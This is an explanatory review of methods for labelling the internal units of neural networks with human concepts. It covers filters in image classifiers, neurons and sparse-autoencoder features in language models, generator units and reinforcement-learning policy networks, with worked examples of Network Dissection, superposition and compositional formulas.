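# Explaining the internal units of neural networks with human concepts: image classifiers, language models, image generators and reinforcement learning agents

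## Units, concepts and what a label claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, and nobody decides in advance what any one part of the network should represent. Researchers still find parts that respond to things a person can name, such as lamps, legal clauses or the location of the goal in a maze. A *unit* is any single part of a network that someone tries to explain on its own. A *label* is the word, formula or sentence that describes what the unit supposedly represents.

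People wrote the first labels for units by looking at images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took a network trained to classify 205 kinds of scene, showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, and asked them to name the common theme. Many units in the later layers detected objects, although the training data contained no object labels. In 2017, Network Dissection automated the naming by comparing units with annotated images, and since 2023 researchers have also used language models to write labels.

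Such labels have practical uses in auditing and editing models. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes how automatic labels revealed neurons sensitive to human faces, even though the dataset's makers had set out to obscure faces. It also reports making an image classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to written text in images, where the text happened to appear with certain classes. Labels could also help with debugging, provided they are correct. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia from a neuron labelled "lung opacity", when the neuron in fact responds to markings particular to one hospital. The wrong label reassures the doctor and hides a fault that a correct label would expose.

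### What counts as a unit

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose natural unit is the *filter*, or channel, a learned pattern detector. Each filter has a small block of weights called the kernel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes how the kernel slides across the input. At each location, the network multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a kernel might have two rows, each with the weights 1 and −1. Over a patch with the values 9 and 1 in both rows, bright on the left and dark on the right, the sum is 9 − 1 + 9 − 1 = 16. Over an evenly bright patch the sum is 0, so the kernel detects one kind of vertical edge.

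The sums form a grid, the activation map, and the network usually sets the negative ones to zero. The kernel runs over pixels in the first layer and over the maps from earlier filters in later layers, so a late filter can respond to an arrangement of simpler patterns, such as a wheel or a bed. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, each of the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer gives a grid of 13 × 13 values, and a high value in the upper left corner means that the filter's pattern occurs in that part of the picture. Researchers who need one number per picture take the maximum or the average of the map. The maximum is high if the pattern occurs anywhere, while the average also depends on how much of the picture the pattern fills. The *activation* of a unit is the number, or grid of numbers, that it gives for an input.

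Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector h, for each token, to which every layer adds something. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, and a *neuron* is one scalar variable inside it. The neuron computes

a = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, w · h multiplies them with the entries of h and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The result is one number for each token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count the neuron as active when that number is positive.

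In the standard form of the block, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in full in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each neuron also has a second set of weights v, and the block adds a times v to the token's vector. So w determines what the neuron responds to, while v determines what it contributes to the rest of the computation, and the arithmetic doesn't require the two to concern the same concept.

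The other main part of a transformer layer is a set of *attention heads*. For every token, each head determines which positions in the text to copy from and what to copy.

The units of an image generator act before the picture exists, whereas a classifier's units respond to a picture it is given. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures from random numbers, and the second network learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. Its units are filters, as in a classifier. A filter that is active where a lampshade will appear is part of the computation that draws the lampshade, so it cannot be detecting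 it. Because the random numbers mean nothing to a human reader, the researcher has to look for the concept in the finished picture.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The agent's *policy network* takes in the current state of the environment and gives a probability for each possible action. Some agents instead use a network that estimates the future reward of each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. What counts as a unit depends on the agent's input. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional policy network that has, about halfway through, 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) studies agents that take in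 a few quantities, such as height and speed. Their units are individual neurons, in layers of 64.

### Labelling as a search

Most labelling methods treat these cases alike, although they look different. Yan and colleagues define a unit as a function f(x) that returns the unit's activation for an input x. A *concept* is a human-understandable property, which they also represent as a function, c(x). Its value is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether, or how probably, the property is present in x. The values can come from a person who marks each picture with yes or no, or from a second model that estimates a probability. Jiang and colleagues compute them for an agent that lands a spacecraft. Their concept "low altitude" equals 1 when the height is between 0 and 0.52, and 0 otherwise.

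Labelling is then a search. The researcher fixes a set C of candidate concepts and a measure sim(f, c) of how well a unit and a concept match, and picks the candidate with the highest value:

ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), over all c in C.

The researcher records f and c on a finite set of inputs, the *probing dataset*, and computes their similarity there, because nobody can evaluate them on every possible input. Depending on the method, the similarity measure may be a correlation, an overlap or a share of correct answers.

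Suppose, as a made-up example, that a unit is active on four of ten photographs. Let sim be the share of photographs on which the unit and the concept agree, meaning that the unit is active and the concept is present, or neither. Lamps appear in those four photographs and one other, so "lamp" agrees with the unit on nine of the ten. Bedrooms appear in three of the four and in two others, so "bedroom" agrees on seven. A dog appears in one photograph, where the unit is inactive, so "dog" agrees on five. The procedure labels the unit "lamp" because that concept has the highest sim.

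If "lamp" is removed from C, the search returns "bedroom" with a fairly high score of 0.7, because an arg max always returns some concept unless the researcher sets a minimum score. One remedy is to enlarge C. Jiang and colleagues join simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents a search over free text. But a larger set also contains more concepts that match a unit by chance.

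The probing dataset matters as much. If the hospital's marking appeared on every X-ray with lung opacity and on no others, the functions for "opacity" and "marking" would have identical values on the whole dataset. Any measure computed from those values would give both concepts the same score, and collecting more scans from the same hospital would not help. The error in the pneumonia example can therefore occur even when the search has no flaw.

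Attention heads don't fit this scheme well because a head produces an attention pattern and an output vector rather than a single activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) leaves heads out of its framework for that reason. Labels for heads tend to name a relation, such as the one from a country to its capital, and researchers have to find these labels in other ways.

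### The input claim and the output claim

Someone who labels a unit "lamp" may be making either of two claims. The *input claim* is that the unit is active when and only when the concept is present. The *output claim* is that changing the unit changes the network's output in the way the concept implies.

A label can be right about what a unit responds to but wrong about what the unit does in the network. The low-fuel light on a car's dashboard is a similar case. In a working car, the light comes on when the tank is nearly empty and at no other time, so "low fuel" describes very well what it responds to, but removing the bulb doesn't change how the engine runs.

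Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based and output-based explanations by the function each approximates. An input-based explanation approximates the function from the input x to the unit's activation f(x). An output-based explanation approximates how the network's output depends on the value z to which the unit is set, with the other activations in its layer left unchanged. They think an ideal explanation would cover both functions, with a separate description for each if necessary.

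The search over sim(f, c) directly tests only the input claim, because it compares the concept with the unit's activations without changing anything. It doesn't establish the output claim, even in a generator, where the concept appears in the output. A filter may be active wherever trees appear because its activity happens to vary with that of another filter that produces the trees.

In language models, the inputs that activate a unit can differ in meaning from the unit's effect on the output. The units in these examples are "features", a term that covers both neurons and directions, which are fixed combinations of neurons. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it shifts the model's output towards war. Both descriptions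 are correct, and together they show that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, so a method that looks only at inputs would probably classify it as uninterpretable.

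Researchers mean different things when they say that a neuron corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues would say that a neuron corresponds to "blue" only if it is active on the word, stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Many published labels have passed only the first part of that test.

The most direct way to check the output claim is *ablation*, which means removing the unit's contribution and seeing what changes. Bau and colleagues force the chosen unit to output zero, without altering or retraining the rest of the network. If the output claim holds for a generator's "tree" units, ablating them should make the trees shrink or vanish while the buildings stay. Other researchers substitute a typical value, such as the unit's average, because zero is an abnormal input for the later layers if the unit is rarely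 near zero. Researchers can also increase a unit's activation. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in their maze network to a high value, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. If a neuron is active on both legal clauses and cake recipes, a search for one concept will return whichever scores better, and the label will omit the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in large language models seem to correspond to one clean concept only rarely.

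The same work proposes an explanation called *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. In one example, a small network has to fit five concepts into two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so reading off one concept picks up some interference from the others. This interference does little harm when each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts will seldom occur together. A single neuron is one axis of the space, and it responds to unrelated things because several of the stored directions have a component along it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the main theoretical problem as how many dimensions a layer needs for its concepts to remain readable despite the interference.

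Superposition is a less settled explanation for polysemantic neurons in real language models than it often sounds. Feldhus and Kopf describe these neurons as a consequence of superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. It seems safer to treat superposition as one possible cause of the mixed responses observed in these neurons.

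If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be used to look for those combinations. An SAE is an added network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the numbers in the list. The penalty keeps most entries at zero, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept. Many entries do respond more cleanly than neurons. Each entry gives one number per token, so it is a function f(x) and can be labelled with the same search. However, the entries belong to the added network, so a label on one of them describes the original network only as far as the reconstruction is accurate.

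## Deciding whether a single unit is the right thing to explain

Before searching for labels, an analyst has to choose what to label: the network's own filters and neurons, directions that combine several of them, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The search returns a label for any of these, so getting one doesn't show that the choice was good. If a network represents a concept along a direction that no single unit matches, an analyst who looks only at units won't find one that fits the concept well.

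### Rotating a layer of filters

Single units might have no special status. Earlier researchers had found that random weighted sums of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves, and *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took this as its default assumption. If it is right, labelling a filter "lamp" reveals little about how the network organises its concepts, because almost any weighted sum of units would also have received some label. The rival hypothesis is that training aligns concepts with individual units.

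To decide between the two, they used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 205 kinds of scene. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 filters of its fifth convolutional layer, conv5. The rotation replaces the activations f(x) with Qf(x), so each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. If there were only two filters, one for lamps and one for dogs, a 45-degree rotation would give the units (lamp + dog)/√2 and (dog − lamp)/√2. The second would still pick out dogs, but the first would be active for both lamps and dogs, so neither word would describe it well. With 256 filters, nearly every new unit mixes many old ones.

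The rotation loses no information. If we modify the rest of the network, g, to undo the rotation first, the output stays the same, since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). Any change in interpretability therefore comes only from the choice of axes.

Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors, the distinct concepts that at least one unit matched well enough by intersection over union (IoU), an overlap score explained in the next section. The rotated layer had 80% fewer than the original. They also tried partial rotations, and larger rotations reduced the count more. If all directions were as interpretable as units, rotation would have changed which concepts were detected but left their number about the same.

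Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had started with more. To check whether a network can learn from rotated activations, they froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones, which reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. A layer can evidently be about as useful to the network when its single units are much harder for a person to interpret.

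A likely reason units have a special status is that each layer applies a nonlinear function to every unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

The experiment counts against the view that all directions are equally interpretable. It doesn't establish that units are the best directions, because Bau and colleagues compared them only with random ones. If the network represented "bicycle" along the sum of two particular filters, a random rotation would miss that direction as well as the filters. The experiment also doesn't show that each detector responds to only one concept. A filter counted as a detector once its IoU passed 0.04, a threshold low enough that it could also respond to a second concept.

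The alignment also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found markedly fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations. They suspect this technique makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### Concepts spread over several units

Bau and colleagues expected from past experience that a concept would often align with a combination of units. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi tested this in 2018 with a method called Net2Vec. For each concept, they fitted one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the filters' activation maps marked the concept's region in annotated pictures. They then compared this combination with the best single filter. They found that most concepts required several filters and that many filters helped represent more than one concept.

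A fitted combination of filters has a built-in advantage over the best single filter, because it can match that filter by giving every other filter a weight of zero. It can do worse only on pictures that weren't used to fit it. Fitting also requires annotated examples of the concept, so it can locate a known concept but cannot discover what an unexplained filter responds to.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons, and varied k. If a classifier with k = 1 does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron carries the concept, whereas accuracy that keeps rising with k means the concept is spread across several neurons.

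Superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, could explain why concepts are spread across neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might have to represent three concepts, such as taxes, violins and glaciers. A text about taxes gives the activations (1, 0), one about violins gives (0, 1), and one about glaciers gives (0.6, 0.8). A text about two of these topics gives the sum of their activations. To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the products, and treats the concept as present if the sum is above 0.9.

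On a text about glaciers, the sum is 0.6 for taxes, 0.8 for violins and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for glaciers, so the next layer detects only glaciers. It also handles texts about taxes alone or violins alone correctly. But a text about both taxes and violins has activations (1, 1), which makes the sum for glaciers 1.4, and the next layer detects glaciers that aren't there. If each topic independently appears in one text in a hundred, this happens in about one text in 10,000, which may be an acceptable error rate for representing a third concept.

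The problem is worse for someone labelling the neurons. The first neuron is active on taxes and, more weakly, on glaciers, and the second is active on violins and glaciers. Choosing the best concept for each neuron would give the labels "taxes" and "violins" and leave out "glaciers". Labelling the direction (0.6, 0.8) would capture glaciers.

If concepts share units because there are too few, widening a layer should give more concepts their own unit. Zhou and colleagues widened the conv5 layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units and found many more distinct detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. These results fit superposition up to a point, but they fit equally well with a layer that uses extra units to draw finer distinctions.

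### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the standard way to look for them. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that this search could work because, when each concept is rare, only a few are present at once, and usually only one small combination of them could have produced a given set of activations.

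An SAE's reconstruction evidently leaves out some of what a language model uses to predict text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the activations at one layer are replaced with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Critics in 2025 found faults in the entries themselves. One is splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several narrower entries, so the size of the SAE partly determines which concepts an analyst finds. Another is absorption. An entry for "words beginning with S" may stay at zero on "snake" because a separate entry for snakes activates instead. The label then fits most examples but has exceptions that nobody would guess from it. Other critics found that methods that learn from labelled examples were often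 better than SAEs at detecting or steering a chosen concept. The independent researcher Omar Claflin reports that SAEs with good reconstructions still have polysemantic entries.

### The return to neurons in language models

These faults would matter less if neurons were clearly worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, doubted that anyone had compared the two fairly. They studied circuits, small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour, in Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model favours "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top k and set all others of the same kind to their average activation. A circuit is good if keeping a small k preserves the preference and removing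 only those k units destroys it.

Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing, where the nonlinear function makes the neurons' axes special, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

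They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 influential neurons. They manually picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

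The neurons in a small circuit may still be hard to label, though. The experiment on verbs shows that a small number of neurons account for most of the model's behavior on that task, but each of them could still have several unrelated functions. In the Dallas example, the labels cover only the neurons whose descriptions made sense, fewer than one in ten of those the tracing returned. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

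Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found sparsity on ordinary text too. They studied a Qwen model that activates only 4,096 of its MLP neurons per layer for each token. When they kept the 320 most strongly active of these and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models are getting harder to explain by this measure, because there are more labels to read for a single prediction.

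### Groups of neurons as the unit

If neurons work in groups, it may make more sense to label the group than the single neuron. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for recurring groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. For each of ten million passages, they estimated every neuron's influence on the next token and kept the five most influential neurons per layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

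They tested each community on new passages in two ways. First, they set its neurons to zero, which should change the prediction substantially. Second, they kept its neurons and set the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except for a few that are influential almost everywhere. This should preserve the prediction. They also checked that the layers mattered for the passage at all.

One community consists of six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On random passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal prediction. When they instead kept those six and four of the always-influential neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons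 in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

This group shows how labelling neurons one at a time can mislead. With the rest of those layers switched off, one of the six neurons recovers most of the behaviour by itself, reducing the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing that neuron from the full group has almost no effect, because the others compensate. An analyst who labelled it correctly and then tested the label by ablation would probably have rejected the label. Other communities compensate less for a lost neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

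Most of the model's behaviour falls outside these groups. The groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contribution of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of passages. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up the largest class. The search covers only the last token of each passage and puts each neuron in one group at a time, so it may well miss other groups. For now, the evidence for small, reusable groups is strongest for grammar, set phrases, formatting and some arithmetic.

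### Whether polysemantic neurons are really mixed

The largest challenge to superposition came from a researcher who had helped establish the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) re-examines InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

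He calls this process recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones too. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might take the letters and the phrase for unrelated concepts.

Two further observations support his case. After some changes to InceptionV1's architecture that kept the model size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Neurons in many current models can take negative as well as positive values, and a pole is one of these two signs of a neuron's activation.

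Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and reactions were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood.

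The 90% figure also depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with how weak an activation can be and still count, and with how similar two uses must be to count as "one thing". A person who already knows that a neuron responds to cats and cars can often think of something they share. Having the same raters judge random directions under the same rules would help show how much of the 90% comes from their ingenuity. Even if he is right, a short label can mislead, as when "DIY" only partly describes a neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

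Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" on both a question about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, for the evangelist, although the two topics seem unrelated. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it easier to state what many neurons contribute to the output, but an analyst who wants to know when the "John" neuron is active still has to list both contexts.

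### What to choose in practice

Some of the groups that did most to develop these methods have moved away from complete decompositions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, but he also judges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving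 tractable.

One such translator doesn't use units at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a whole activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. This is useful for finding out what a model represents at a given moment. It doesn't identify the part of the network responsible, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

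For an analyst who does want to label parts, native units need no further training, leave no reconstruction error, and can be ablated directly. They are a sensible first choice for filters and for MLP neurons, where the nonlinear function gives the axes a special role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the model about as well as trained methods.

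A fitted direction is the better choice when the analyst already knows the concept and has examples of it, because the only task left is to detect it. SAEs are most useful where the concepts are unknown and the axes have no special role. The vector that a transformer keeps for each token is one such place, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one by one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, where Cammarata works, says he expects researchers to keep using separate tools for the token vectors, the MLP blocks and the attention heads. He also describes vision models in which "rabbit" takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, so even a single direction would be too small a unit.

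Whatever an analyst chooses to explain, they can use the control from the rotation experiment by running the same labelling method on the chosen units and on an equal number of random directions in the same layer, then comparing the scores. If the random directions score just as well, the labels reflect the method more than the units.

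## Labelling image filters from annotated pictures

If people have marked the lamps in many pictures, a researcher can check whether a filter's activation map is high in the same places. Network Dissection, the 2017 method used for the counts in the rotation experiment, automatically makes this comparison for every filter in a layer and every concept in a large annotated dataset.

### Network Dissection step by step

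Bau and colleagues built the dataset, Broden, by merging five existing collections of annotated pictures. It has 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Some concepts are far more common than others, with an average of 38 pictures per scene label and 59,250 per colour.

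The procedure for one filter is as follows:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the filter's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every location in every picture.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations. A map of 13 × 13 values is much coarser than a picture, so bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
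4. Mark each pixel 1 if the enlarged map reaches T there, and 0 if it doesn't. The result is a binary mask M(x) for each picture x.
5. Compare the masks with the annotated regions L(x) of each concept, using intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums include every picture with at least one label of the same kind as the concept. Because the method adds up pixels before dividing, a perfect match in a single picture has little effect on the IoU. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the filter's label, and the filter counts as a detector of it if that IoU is above 0.04.

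Suppose a filter's masks cover 40,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 60,000, and the two overlap on 10,000. The union is 40,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 90,000 pixels, so the IoU is 10,000/90,000, or about 0.11. That is nearly three times the required score, although three quarters of the masked area lies outside the lamps and the masks miss five sixths of the lamp area.

The cut-off itself requires much less. If the mask and the concept have equal areas and share a fraction p of that area, the IoU is p/(2 − p), which exceeds 0.04 when p is above 0.077.

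Such an overlap can still be well above chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover a random 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Very large concepts, however, can be unable to meet the cut-off. The mask covers only about 0.5% of pixels, so a colour that covers 20% of them can score at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the filter responds only to that colour. The score therefore depends partly on how close the concept and the mask are in size. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

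### What people think of the labels

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels their method gave to filters in an AlexNet that classifies scenes. They kept only the filters for which raters had accepted a description written by another person, which left 194 of the 256 filters in conv5, the last convolutional layer. Raters then saw a phrase with 15 picture patches that strongly activated a filter, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. According to Zhou and colleagues, the raters didn't know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase. In conv5, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the method's labels.

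The 71% is a share of the filters that people had already described, so it leaves out the 62 hardest ones. The raters also saw only strong responses, so they could not tell whether a "lamp" filter stays inactive on many lamps or responds more weakly to something else.

The results varied by layer and by kind of concept. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of the human labels. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's small vocabulary of colours and textures. Even in conv5, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

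The check also shows how the filters' concepts change with depth. Of the 57 first-layer filters with accepted descriptions, 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. Of the 194 in conv5, 12 responded to colours and 114 to objects.

Labelling methods can be tested on the outputs of segmentation networks, which outline objects in pictures, because the class of each output map is known. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) found that Network Dissection named the correct class for about 95% of the outputs of two such networks. For three ordinary classifiers, whose outputs are single numbers without a location, it was right only about 19% of the time. The method seems to work well when a unit outlines something in the concept vocabulary, but few hidden filters do that as cleanly as an output trained for it.

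### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Even the best single word may be too simple to describe a filter. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) keep the masks and the IoU score but replace the single concept with a logical formula. The formula combines Broden's labels, which they call atomic concepts, using AND, OR and NOT. For example, "water AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled "water" but not "blue".

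Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, with 1,105 atomic concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three of those concepts, far too many to score one by one. They therefore used *beam search*, in which they scored all single concepts, kept the best ten, extended each of those with every other concept, kept the best ten results, and so on.

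Suppose a filter's mask consists of ten patches, and the search keeps two formulas at each step. A formula's IoU is the number of patches it covers inside the mask, divided by the sum of ten and the number it covers outside.

| Formula | Inside the mask | Outside the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 6 | 4 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| river | 3 | 1 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| blue | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| water OR river | 9 | 5 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
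| water AND NOT blue | 6 | 1 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| river AND NOT blue | 3 | 0 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 9 | 1 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 9 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The search first keeps "water" and "river". In the first extension step, it combines each with the other concepts and keeps "water OR river" and "water AND NOT blue". In the second, it extends those two, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" gets the highest score, 0.82. "Blue" scores zero on its own, so it could never be this filter's label in Network Dissection, but excluding it removes four of the five patches where there is water but the filter doesn't respond.

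In ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. One filter had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17. The filter seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single label for them in the dataset.

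Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen filters and judged that 69% expressed a meaningful combination, while 31% joined at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful formulas, 50 listed related words, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 listed things that share a visual pattern the formula doesn't name. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a filter for vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. The formula lists places where the rails occur, and a person still has to look at the pictures to see what those places have in common. The remaining 10 formulas narrowed a concept down, as in the water example.

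### Using formulas to fool the classifier

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 feeds almost directly into the class scores, so Mu and Andreas could identify which filters contribute most to each class. They used the formulas to design "copy-paste" adversarial examples, crudely edited pictures that should change the prediction. One of the main contributors to "swimming hole" is a filter for water that isn't blue. When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks trained on the same scenes. Another filter contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made ResNet-18 predict "clean room", though other networks did not make this mistake.

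These examples are better evidence than a high IoU, because Mu and Andreas used the formula to predict what the whole network would do with a new picture. But they support the output claim only indirectly, because Mu and Andreas changed the picture rather than the filter, and blue water presumably alters the activations of many other filters too. They also chose the examples by hand, so it is hard to say how often a formula would lead to a successful edit. They warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

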